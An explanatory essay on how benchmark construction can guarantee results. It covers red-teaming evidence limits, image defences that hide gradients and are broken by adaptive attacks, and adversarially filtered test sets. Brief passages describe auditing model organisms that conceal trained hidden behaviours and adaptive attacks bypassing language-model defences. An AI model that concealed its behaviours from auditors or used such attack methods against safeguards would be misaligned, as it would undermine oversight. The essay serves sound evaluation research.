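# When the construction of a benchmark guarantees the result for whole classes of methods

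## What a benchmark result can and cannot tell you

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule and rules on what the tested systems may see. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models and to compare methods, such as techniques for making a model robust or for detecting when it deceives. NIST, the US standards agency, called automated benchmarks "a common measurement instrument" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) and added that they cannot meet every objective of an evaluation. A benchmark cannot separate good methods from bad ones if its construction determines their scores in advance. Some safety benchmarks have this defect, which is easy to miss because the scores look like any others.

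A dowser walks over a field with a forked stick and chooses a drilling spot where the stick dips. Suppose ten dowsers each choose a spot in the same field, and their score is the share of holes that reach water. If groundwater lies under the whole field, dowsers, hydrologists and people choosing spots at random would all score 100%. *Water Dowsing*, a US Geological Survey page, explains the apparent success of many dowsers the same way: given enough rain and the right geology, "it is difficult not to drill and find water".

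The dowsers, the hydrologist and the child all belong to one method class, meaning all the methods that share some defining property. Here the property is only that the method names a spot in this field. Their perfect score is a guaranteed result because it follows from the construction of the contest, whether or not the stick does anything. An informative result is one that would probably have been different if the claim people cite it for were false (philosophers of science speak of severe tests). In a field with no water, everyone would score zero, including the hydrologist, and this guaranteed failure would be just as uninformative. But if the organisers also asked for the depth and quantity of the water, the child would probably lose, and a dowser's success would be informative.

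The airline part of τ-bench, a benchmark for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), includes some deliberately impossible customer requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, which the agent should recognise and decline. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returns only empty responses. It passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%. The scoring rule counts an empty response to an impossible request as a success, so any agent that does nothing is guaranteed 38%. An agent that acts can score higher or lower depending on its ability. The guarantee therefore applies to a particular benchmark and class of methods, and the same benchmark may still be informative about other methods.

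### The parts of a benchmark

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and treated each as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In its example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match between the model's short answer and the correct one. Each word problem is an item, and its correct answer is the item's label. In safety benchmarks, the label is often a category, such as "harmful" or "harmless". The metric turns the model's answers and the labels into a score. Metrics are usually crude. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) found that 79% of 210 safety benchmarks rely mainly or wholly on pass–fail rates.

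Rules of access get less attention than the other parts, though they can decide the outcome. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the model receives the text of a bug report and the code as it stood before the repair, and must write a change to the code without seeing the tests. It passes only if every test then succeeds. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, calls this part of the design "task settings" in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). These determine how a model receives the items and how it may solve them, and are distinct from the "scoring settings".

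When a benchmark compares safety methods, its access rules mostly concern the model's internals. Black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods can also use its internal activations or weights. One white-box method is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property. To give detection methods something to detect, researchers often build a model organism, which is a model they train to have a known unwanted behaviour.

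*AuditBench* (2026) tests how well an automated investigator with different sets of tools can uncover hidden behaviours in 56 model organisms. Each model has one of 14 such behaviours, which it does not disclose when asked. The investigator did best with black-box tools, but its success also varied greatly with how the models had acquired the behaviours. Those trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations, so the result is not enough to conclude that white-box tools are weaker in general.

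### Strict guarantees and near-guarantees

Sometimes one can prove that every method in a class must get a certain score. For example, the hidden tests for one SWE-bench Verified problem, from the Python tool pylint, import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions. Any repair without a function of that name is guaranteed to fail on import, however well it works.

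The guarantee is weaker for models that see only the bug report, since a model might guess the name. A near-guarantee makes one outcome overwhelmingly likely but not certain, and whether this problem is one depends on how easy the name is to guess. A benchmark can also nearly guarantee success. GPT-2, a model from 2019, cannot produce a weapon design, as Yu and colleagues point out. It would therefore get a perfect safety score on a benchmark of requests for weapon designs, without any tendency to refuse requests.

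An exception to a strict guarantee means there is a mistake in the proof or the code, but an exception to a near-guarantee can be the most interesting thing in the data. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its staff considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a fact from the release notes, that the parameter was introduced around version 4.1 of the software. The problem revealed leaked data fairly well, although it was nearly useless as a test of programming.

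### Four faults that are easy to confuse with a guarantee

Leaked test data is a separate fault. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's problems. All three could reproduce the original human repair or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do this from a task's identification number alone. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark as a result. Leakage inflates scores only for models trained on the material, and new, private items of the same design would fix it. New items would not fix the dowsing contest, because any other field with water under all of it would also produce a score of 100%.

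The top scores on a saturated benchmark look very much like a guaranteed success. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation as the loss of reliable power to tell the top models apart, close to the highest score that seems attainable. The study divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the statistical uncertainty of that gap, and on this measure 29 of 60 language benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. An old, weak model would still do badly on a saturated benchmark, whereas even the child with the stone gets a perfect score when success is guaranteed. If the benchmark was valid, saturation can be good news, because it means that models have mastered the task. The paper uses "stagnation" for cases where the top models are indistinguishable but still short of the ceiling. It lists flaws in the benchmark itself among the possible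 causes, and a guaranteed failure would produce similar scores.

Scores from small samples are noisy. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for putting error bars on evaluations, warns that a two-point gap between models is often within the noise even on a few thousand items. If two models each get about 80% of 2,000 independent items right, the standard error of the difference between them is about 1.3 points. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) includes error bars for a tool-use benchmark of just 20 questions, where each question is worth five points. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16% of the benchmark papers they reviewed. Adding items fixes this problem, but if anything it makes a guaranteed result more misleading. The dowsers still score 100% after a thousand wells, and the result looks more solid because the error bar is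 now tiny.

Benchmarks that measure the wrong thing can be hard to distinguish from those with guaranteed results. Their problem is construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the phenomenon that the benchmark stands for. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles larger ones. The score still depends on something about the model, though, and supports a narrower claim than people might like to make. A guaranteed result shows only that the method belongs to the class the guarantee covers, which you already knew.

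Guaranteed results are worth distinguishing from poor construct validity, even though one could treat them as its extreme case. A common remedy for poor validity is to make the task more realistic, but that would not help the dowsing contest, which already uses a real field and a real drilling rig. Zhu and colleagues come close to treating the two as one problem with their condition of "task validity", which requires that a task be solvable if and only if the agent has the ability in question. The do-nothing agent on τ-bench breaks that condition.

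### How much a result should change your mind

The amount of information in a result has a standard measure, the likelihood ratio. It is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the same result if the claim is false:

LR = P(result | claim true) / P(result | claim false)

Your odds on the claim after seeing the result should be your earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. In the dowsing contest, a perfect score has probability 1 whether or not dowsing works, so the ratio is 1 and nobody's odds should change. For a near-guarantee, the two probabilities might be 0.99 and 0.97, which gives a ratio of 1.02 and should barely change the odds. The absolute value of the ratio's base-2 logarithm gives the strength of the evidence in bits, so a ratio of 2 or one half is one bit and a ratio of 1 is zero bits.

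Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this measure to red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model. Its central notion is the evidential ceiling, the most that a single result could shift the odds given a limit on the amount of testing. Suppose a tester runs 520 prompts, the size of a well-known set called AdvBench, and sees no harmful output. If the model's harm rate is 0.1%, as claimed, the probability of this result is 0.999^520, or about 59%. If the rate is half that, the probability is about 77%. The ratio of the two probabilities is 0.77, so someone who started at even odds would only lower the chance of the higher rate from 50% to 44%.

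Kaur then extends the calculation from single prompts to whole red-teaming campaigns. If a campaign elicits harm at a rate of 0.9 from unsafe models and 0.1 from safe ones, a clean run has probability 0.1 for an unsafe model and 0.9 for a safe one. The ratio is one ninth, so a single clean run provides 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is safe. The fixed prompts of the previous paragraph would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide as much. If a campaign instead elicits harm at a rate of 0.9 from safe and unsafe models alike, a clean run has probability 0.1 either way and provides zero bits, however many times it is repeated. Kaur offers these rates only as illustrations, but they expose a weakness in common practice. When a team reports only its 90% success rate against unsafe models, readers cannot tell which of the two kinds of campaign it ran. A different scoring rule would not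 make the second kind informative, because by the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, relabelling or aggregating a result cannot add evidence that the raw result lacked.

The rarer a harm is, the closer a fixed set of prompts comes to guaranteeing the result. The table gives Kaur's figures for using 520 prompts to tell whether a model has the stated harm rate or half of it. The last column shows how many harmless answers in a row would shift the odds tenfold toward the lower rate.

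| Harm rate | Evidence from a clean sheet | Evidence from one harmful output | Clean prompts for a tenfold shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3.779 bits toward safety | 2.772 bits toward safety | 458 |
| 0.1% | 0.375 bits toward safety | 0.625 bits toward risk | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.038 bits toward safety | 0.963 bits toward risk | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 0.004 bits toward safety | 0.996 bits toward risk | 460,514 |

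The odd result in the top row is correct, because a model with a 1% harm rate should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so a single one is evidence for the lower rate. In the bottom row, even the riskier model produces no harmful outputs 99.5% of the time. A clean result is nearly guaranteed here because the sample is so small. With 100,000 prompts the figure would fall to 37%, so more testing would help in principle, whereas it never helps a campaign that works equally well on safe and unsafe models.

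Kaur wrote the paper to argue against people who conclude from this that safety benchmarks are worthless. It argues that benchmarks are informative "about a specific and computable set of propositions". For a harm with a 1% rate, AdvBench is large enough to shift the odds more than tenfold. For rarer harms, zero harmful outputs in 520 prompts still supports an upper bound on the rate of 0.57%, or about one in 174, at 95% confidence. A laboratory could publish that bound at no extra cost, but it cannot certify the absence of very rare harms this way. If nobody can afford to run more than 100,000 prompts, then for harms with a rate below roughly 1.4 in 100,000, a result of zero harmful outputs cannot even halve the odds of the higher rate.

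These figures are somewhat generous because they treat every prompt as an independent trial, while real benchmarks contain families of near-paraphrases. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of 0.1 within each, the effective sample size is about 29% of the nominal size, so 520 prompts count for about 150. Kaur also concedes that the elicitation rates are hard to obtain, especially the rate at which a procedure draws harm from a safe model. That difficulty mostly disappears for guaranteed results. If you know that two probabilities are equal, you know their ratio is 1 without knowing either value, and you can often establish that they are equal from the design alone, before running any tests.

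## Fixed attacks that cannot break certain image defences

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model misread it. In the standard case, the model is an image classifier and the altered picture looks unchanged to a person. Researchers usually test a defence by attacking every image in a test set and measuring robust accuracy, the share of images that the defended classifier still labels correctly. The attack is part of the benchmark because it produces the test items. In 2017 and 2018, several papers at a leading conference reported high robust accuracy against attacks that had little chance of succeeding, and a reader could often have worked this out from the design.

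### Why attacks follow the gradient

The attacker has to keep the change small, commonly by moving no pixel value by more than 8/256 of its range, or about 0.031. Even a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 such values, and random changes within the limit rarely fool a classifier, so the attacker needs to know which values to change and in which direction. The attacker can get this from the gradient of the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the classifier becomes less confident in the correct label. One gradient computation gives the rate at which the loss rises with each pixel value. Developers train networks with the same kind of computation, so it is fast and every toolkit includes it.

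Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write the usual attack as one step that the attacker repeats. Under the pixel limit above it is:

x_next = Proj(x + α · sign(∇L(x, y)))

Here x is the current image, y its correct label, L the loss and α a small step size. Each pass moves every pixel value up or down by α, whichever raises the loss, and Proj pulls back any value that has gone past the limit. An undefended classifier soon misclassifies the image.

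Suppose a defence first rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes its rounded value, so the loss doesn't change and the gradient is exactly zero. The formula then adds zero on every pass, and the attack ends with the image it started from. Robust accuracy is therefore guaranteed to match accuracy on practically untouched images. The classifier behind the rounding may be as fragile as ever, and an attacker who knew which pixels near a rounding threshold to push to the next level could still change the label.

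Randomness has a similar but weaker effect. If the defence resizes the image by a random amount, the gradient exists but differs from run to run, and a step that helps the attack on one run may do nothing on the next. In both cases, robust and fragile classifiers both get high scores, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2018) likewise argues, in geometric terms, that hiding the gradient does not meaningfully change the boundary between the classes, which determines robustness.

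### A defence that removed the gradient on purpose

In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tried five ways of cleaning an image before it reaches the classifier. The three simple ones were cropping and rescaling, rounding to eight levels, and JPEG compression. The fourth, total variance minimisation, drops a random half of the pixels and reconstructs the smoothest image that fits the rest. The fifth, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from small patches in a database of a million clean ones. They recommend the last two because these are random and very hard to differentiate, and write that a strong defence of this type "should, therefore, be non-differentiable and randomized". They dismiss median filtering as probably weak because an attacker can compute gradients through it.

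Guo and colleagues first attacked an undefended network (a ResNet-50) with four standard methods, then transformed the resulting images and gave them back to the same network. It classified 40–60% correctly after cropping and 30–40% after total variance minimisation or quilting, when the most one could expect was 76%. They next retrained the network on transformed images but reused the earlier adversarial images, so these attacks had also been aimed at the undefended network. Quilting defeated 80–90% of them, and the best combination of defences and networks reached about 71% accuracy.

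In a later experiment, the team made new adversarial images against the retrained networks, but still without taking the transformation into account. The better defences classified up to half of these images correctly, while rounding and JPEG compression did badly. Some defences failed, so the outcome was not strictly guaranteed, but it is easy to see which ones would do well. JPEG compression barely changes an image, so a perturbation aimed at the network behind it mostly survives. Quilting replaces every patch, so hardly any of the perturbation remains.

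These scores measure how well the defences work against an attacker who has the network but does not know about the transformation. Guo and colleagues stated that assumption and left attacks designed for their defences to future work. However, they aimed to build defences that would still work when the attacker had information about them, and the experiments provide very little evidence on whether they succeeded.

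Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) supplied the missing test in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. A cleaned image looks much like the original, so they computed the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing, but still ran that step in full to get the classifier's answer. For the random steps, they averaged the gradient over many draws. Accuracy fell to 0% for the strongest of the defences, at the smallest perturbation that Guo's team had considered. The defence's creators replied that it might hold up better against an attacker who did not know the exact quilting process, which may be true but is a much narrower claim.

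### Seven defences out of nine

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where a defence's design leaves the attacker without a useful gradient. They distinguish three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because of rounding. Stochastic gradients vary with the defence's random choices. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows extremely large on its way back to the pixels.

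They then examined every defence accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, that was claimed to withstand an attacker with full access but had no mathematical proof. Of these nine defences, seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker. The table lists four for which both an earlier and a later accuracy are available.

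| Defence | What spoils the gradient | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under a suitable attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding, which turns pixel values into discrete codes | Codes change in jumps | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations (Guo and colleagues) | Non-differentiable and random steps | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which redraws the image with a generative model | Very long computation | 46% | 9% |

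The creators of random resizing had considered a stronger attack, over a larger set of random choices, but rejected it as "computationally impossible". A fifth defence, which randomly switches off neurons, also fell to 0% accuracy. Its original evaluation had taken only one step along the gradient from a single random draw, but averaging over ten draws gave a useful direction. A method for detecting adversarial images dropped to 5%. The attack that only partly succeeded was the one on Defense-GAN, which kept 55% accuracy.

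The two defences that survived both use adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples until it gets them right. They kept 47% and 15% accuracy, and the attacks could not push either below what its creators had claimed. Before the re-test, these numbers would have looked unimpressive next to the 80% reported for thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training. Adversarial training alone scored about 50%, so the encoding appeared to add 30 points. Under the new attack the combination scored 30%, which means the encoding had made the classifier worse. The likely cause is that the combined model had been trained against the same weak attack that was later used to test it.

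### Symptoms of an attack that is not working

Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that a defence is hiding its gradients. They are easiest to understand if you imagine a perfect attack, which always finds an adversarial example if one exists within the limit.

If an attack can change an image without limit, it should succeed on every image, because it could replace a photograph of a cat with a photograph of a dog. Unless the classifier gives everything the same label, any failure is due to a flaw in the attack. The attack is also flawed if it finds no adversarial example for an image where random sampling has shown that one exists.

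Two other signs come from comparing attackers. An attacker who can see inside the network can also run any black-box attack, so full access should never lead to a worse result. Likewise, an attack that takes many steps could have stopped after the first, so it should not do worse than a one-step attack. When it does, the longer search has probably got stuck.

The last sign is a success rate that does not rise when the limit on the attacker's changes is raised. Every image within a smaller limit is also within a larger one, so a perfect attack's success rate cannot fall. It could stay level over a short range, so a plateau is possible, though suspicious. But the rate must eventually reach 100%, so a long plateau needs an explanation.

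At least two of the papers had such a symptom in their own results. Adversarial images made for a different model cut the thermometer defence's accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access to the defence cut it only to 80%. Guo and colleagues observed that quilting's accuracy hardly fell as the attacks became stronger, and counted this in its favour. However, Athalye and colleagues warn that a defence can hide gradients without showing any of these symptoms, so the list cannot rule the problem out.

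### From fixed to adaptive testing

Most attacks in the original papers were fixed, meaning that the evaluators chose them without regard to the particular defence. An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, using everything the threat model (the stated limits on the attacker) allows them to know. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences that faced some adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

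They then took thirteen recent defences, most of which had been through such a test, and broke all thirteen. One common failing was that evaluators had reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without asking what the new one required, so the new defence faced only a fixed attack. This can happen with newer defences that clean images with a diffusion model (a generator that turns noise into pictures). According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), pretending that the cleaning step does nothing is a fair approximation for JPEG compression but a poor one for a diffusion model, which makes substantial changes even to clean images. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) recounts two re-evaluations that put the robust accuracy of such defences at about 46%, below earlier estimates.

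*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks also bypassed twelve recent language-model defences, with success rates above 90% for most, although the majority had shown rates near zero in their original evaluations.

### Planting an example that the attack must find

An attack described as adaptive may still be weak, so evaluators need a way to measure its strength. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) devised a positive control for this in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They alter the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then check whether the original attack finds it.

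Most classifiers consist of a long feature extractor and a simple final layer that turns the features into a label. The test leaves the extractor unchanged, because defences usually act there, and replaces the final layer. For each test image, the evaluator draws one set of random variations well inside the permitted distance and another right at its edge, then trains a new final layer on the extracted features to tell the two sets apart. The inner set includes the original image. If the new layer separates the sets perfectly, every variation in the edge set is an adversarial example for the original image by construction. If it doesn't, the evaluator skips that image. The evaluator then runs the original attack and scores it by the share of images for which it finds an adversarial example. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%.

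The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed the control. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences. For one of the remaining two, the original attack found an adversarial example on the control only 4% of the time. The team saw from the code that the network's normalisation statistics kept changing during the attack. After they fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 100% on the control and cut the defence's robust accuracy from the published 60.15% to at most 1%. The other defence used a detector, which its evaluators had ignored in their attack. A better attack cut its robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

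The control also gives a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio. If an image has no adversarial example, the attack always fails. If it does have one, an attack that scores 4% on the control still fails 96% of the time. The ratio is 1/0.96, or about 1.04, so a failed attack is less than a tenth of a bit of evidence that the image is safe. An attack that just meets the pass mark fails 5% of the time, which gives a ratio of 20. These estimates assume that planted examples are about as hard to find as natural ones, which nobody can check directly.

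That assumption is weak because the evaluator decides how hard the planted examples are to find. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also run a purely random attack, with about the same number of tries, to detect a test that is too easy. In one of the two flawed evaluations that passed, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, so passing meant little. The other used a sound attack but aimed it at the wrong target. The attack tried to move images away from the label the classifier had predicted, so when that label was already wrong, it sometimes corrected the mistake. The control could not reveal this problem because the altered network never mislabels the original image. Passing is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a credible evaluation. Failing discredits the evaluation but does not show whether the defence works. Four of the improved attacks also failed the control,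 even though they had broken their defences.

### Is adaptive testing too expensive?

One can fairly object that adaptive evaluation is demanding. A fixed attack is easy to run and gives everyone comparable numbers, whereas Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Two teams of different skill will get different results for the same defence. Adaptive attacks can also require a lot of computation, although *ADBM* (2024), which tests diffusion-based defences, describes the computational demand of reliable evaluation as "high yet worthwhile".

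I think the objection is right about rankings but wrong about evidence. Standard attacks are a useful first test, because a successful attack shows that a defence is broken, however little thought went into the attack. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks from 2020, gave lower accuracies than the original papers for all but one of more than 50 models, often by over ten points. For one defence that Zimmermann and colleagues examined, accuracy was 32.32% under the original attack, 8.16% under one component of AutoAttack and 0.71% under another. But when a defence survives a fixed attack, the result doesn't show whether the defence is robust or the attack was unsuited to it. A planted-example check would help here and is much easier to standardise than the attacks, though it needs adjusting for unusual architectures.

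AI agents may also reduce the work of attacking each defence. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) had agents write attacks on published image defences. One agent broke 75% of 24 textbook-style versions but only 13% of 51 implementations from real research code. Another broke 21% of the research implementations, and the paper's conference version reports 30% for Claude Opus 4. These models are now well over a year old, so newer ones may do better.

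### What a certificate guarantees

Athalye's team left out two ICLR 2018 defences because they came with proofs. Such certified defences avoid the problem of weak attacks by not relying on attacks at all. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, state the usual property as follows, for an image x₀ with correct label y and a permitted change ε:

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε: f_y(x) − f_i(x) > 0 for all i ≠ y

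This means that the score f_y of the correct label stays above every other label's score, however you change the pixels within the limit. A program called a verifier tries to prove this for each image by computing bounds on the network's possible outputs. Another approach, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a vote. Its certificate holds with high probability rather than certainty because it is based on a sample of the noise.

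The certificate covers only the image, distance and distance measure it specifies. It does not cover a rotation, or a lighting change that changes many pixels by more than ε. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack that Ghiasi and colleagues designed specifically against certified defences, so it is still necessary to consider what else an attacker might do.

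Proofs also take a lot of computation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes six small image classifiers trained to be certifiable. A leading verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 checks and ran out of time on 2,994 of them, including 14.33% of the checks on the worst model. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet satisfactorily combines scale, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

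The proof also has to be correct, and so does the software that produces it. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while networks run on rounded ones, so a case very close to the boundary can come out differently on a real machine. Ordinary bugs have caused bigger problems. In the 2023 competition, no participant found a counterexample to any of the problems in a set that used vision transformers. A tool called Marabou reported that it had verified them all, the same perfect score that a program printing "verified" every time would have got, but its result later turned out to be unsound.

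Zhou and colleagues responded by planting 206 counterexamples of their own in 26 small networks during training. They hid these from ordinary attacks so that verifiers would have to attempt a proof. Three well-established verifiers "proved" properties that were false. Two of them shared a library that made a wrong assumption about one type of layer, and its developers have since fixed the error. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, but when the correct answer is unknown, it still relies on another tool to find a counterexample. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues propose requiring verifiers to output proofs that others can check.

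## Test questions chosen because a model fails them

Weak attacks make fragile defences look robust. Building a test from items that a model has already got wrong creates the opposite distortion, because that model is bound to fail. Researchers call this adversarial filtering, and the model whose mistakes decide which items stay is the filtering model. By about 2020, language models were beating the human baselines on several standard benchmarks, so researchers wanted harder questions, and a strong model's mistakes are an obvious place to look for them.

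### Deleting the pictures a classifier gets right

ImageNet is a standard collection of labelled photographs. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a harder set, ImageNet-A, with 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 of ImageNet's classes.

The team first downloaded candidates from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, where users had already tagged the subject. Two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, then labelled ten crops of each photograph. The team deleted a photograph if either network got any crop right or gave the correct label more than 15% confidence. To keep the mistakes varied, they allowed each confusion, such as a Persian cat labelled as a lynx, at most 15 times. Finally, they hand-picked clear pictures of a single subject. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the limit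 on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the team picked 80 of those.

The two filtering networks score zero on ImageNet-A because the team removed every photograph that either network classified correctly. The filter removed 89% of the dragonfly photographs, which suggests that ResNet-50 can usually recognise a dragonfly in at least one crop. If it had removed only 20%, the final score would still have been zero. ResNet-50's ability therefore affects the share of photographs that survive the filter, but not its score on the finished set.

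The team trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch, and it scored 2.17% on ImageNet-A. The filtering had not used this network, so its failure was not strictly guaranteed, but networks of the same design make mostly the same mistakes. Classifiers usually score 90% or more on ordinary ImageNet photographs of these classes. The team estimated that its own graduate students would get about 90% on ImageNet-A.

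### A test on which a careful person scores zero

Bowman (2021) makes the general argument in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that if a model ever makes a mistake, someone can collect its mistakes into a test set on which it will score zero. This is true whether the model is wrong once in a thousand questions or nearly always. The zero is therefore equally likely whether any given claim about the model's ability is true or false, which means its likelihood ratio is 1. Models that closely resemble the one used to choose the questions should also do badly, regardless of how good they are.

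The argument applies to people too. In many language tasks, annotators disagree because the question calls for judgement, and the benchmark's label is the majority view. Even a perfectly careful person will sometimes side with the minority, and would score 0% on a test set made up of only those items. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on such sets are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities", but treats comparisons between models as a largely separate question.

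One paper had already cited results on ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool particular models, as evidence that language models ignore negation. Bowman worries that understating what models can do damages researchers' credibility and makes it harder to prepare for more capable systems.

A model's zero on questions chosen because it failed them can be entirely luck. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly every time it is asked. You ask each question once and keep the roughly 500 it misses, so its score on the kept set is zero by selection. If you ask those questions again, it will get about 50% right, the same as on the original 1,000. A stricter filter makes no difference in this example. If you keep only the questions it misses three times in a row, about 125 will remain, and it will still get about half of them right on the fourth attempt.

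Real models also have stable strengths and gaps. Suppose a model always answers 600 of the questions correctly, always misses 200, and gets each of the other 200 right half the time. Its accuracy on the full set is 70%. The filter keeps the 200 it always misses and about 100 of the uncertain ones. When you ask again, it gets about 50 of these 300 right, or 17%. In general, if p_i is the probability that the model answers item i correctly, then its expected score on the second attempt is approximately:

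Σ p_i(1 − p_i) / Σ (1 − p_i)

The sums run over all the original items. The result is zero only if the model is always right or always wrong on each item, so a repeat test shows how much of the selection was luck. By this standard, little of ImageNet-A's selection was luck, since even a freshly trained ResNet-50 repeated nearly all the mistakes. The ten-crop and 15% confidence rules probably reduced the role of luck by removing borderline photographs.

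### Eighteen filters on the same questions

A more elaborate method called AFLite uses many weak classifiers to decide which items are easy. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, adapted it to filter test sets. They first trained the filtering model on a small part of the task's training data and used it to turn every item into a list of numbers. They then drew many random subsets of the remaining training items and fitted a simple classifier to each one. Every classifier predicted the labels of the test items, which gave each item a predictability score:

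predictability = correct predictions / all predictions

They deleted the test items whose score reached a set threshold, also removed the most predictable training items, and repeated the process until a round removed few training items. Since the weak classifiers determine which items stay, the full filtering model is not guaranteed to score zero, but Bowman notes that the distortion can still be arbitrarily large.

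Phang's team ran this procedure with 18 different filtering models on four benchmarks, then tested separately trained versions of all 18 on every filtered set. One of the benchmarks was MNLI, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Most models scored 80–90% on the unfiltered MNLI questions. After filtering with the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%; guessing would give about 33%. Scores also fell on two benchmarks of commonsense questions, but most stayed well above chance.

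The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter. On MNLI and a similar benchmark, all the models scored between 35% and 45% under the strongest filters, so a few questions could move a model several places. Phang and colleagues point out that some of this instability is expected, because a stronger filter leaves more questions on which every model is close to guessing. The method may not be at fault for that instability, but the ranking is still no more usable.

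Models also fell in the ranking when the filter was built on the same pretrained model as they were. Almost all of them dropped several places, and none rose. The team saw a similar effect on ANLI, where people had written the second- and third-round questions to fool RoBERTa-Large. Most models scored at chance on these questions, but RoBERTa-Large scored markedly lower. Guessing should get about a third of them right, so a model has to be systematically wrong to do worse, as you would expect if people chose the questions for its mistakes.

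Five people had labelled each MNLI item, and the stronger the filter, the less they agreed about the items that survived. Wrong labels illustrate how filtering can have this effect. If 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer key, a filtering model that knows the correct answer 90% of the time misses 98 of the 980 sound questions and is marked wrong on practically all of the 20 faulty ones. Faulty questions therefore rise from 2% of the original set to 17% of the kept set. With a model that knows 99% of the answers, they make up about two thirds. Phang's team could not tell how many of the low-agreement items were mislabelled and how many were ambiguous or hard.

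### Humanity's Last Exam, from 3% to 74%

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known recent test of this kind, with 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, and each question first went to a panel of leading models. A question with an exact short answer could proceed only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could proceed if the models did worse on average than random guessing. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 produced questions that the models failed. Human experts then reviewed these questions.

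In the first tests, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and OpenAI's o1 8.0%, while o3-mini scored 13.4% on the questions without images. Phan and colleagues describe these low scores as "partially by design" and attribute the scores above zero to randomness in the models' answers. They also warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

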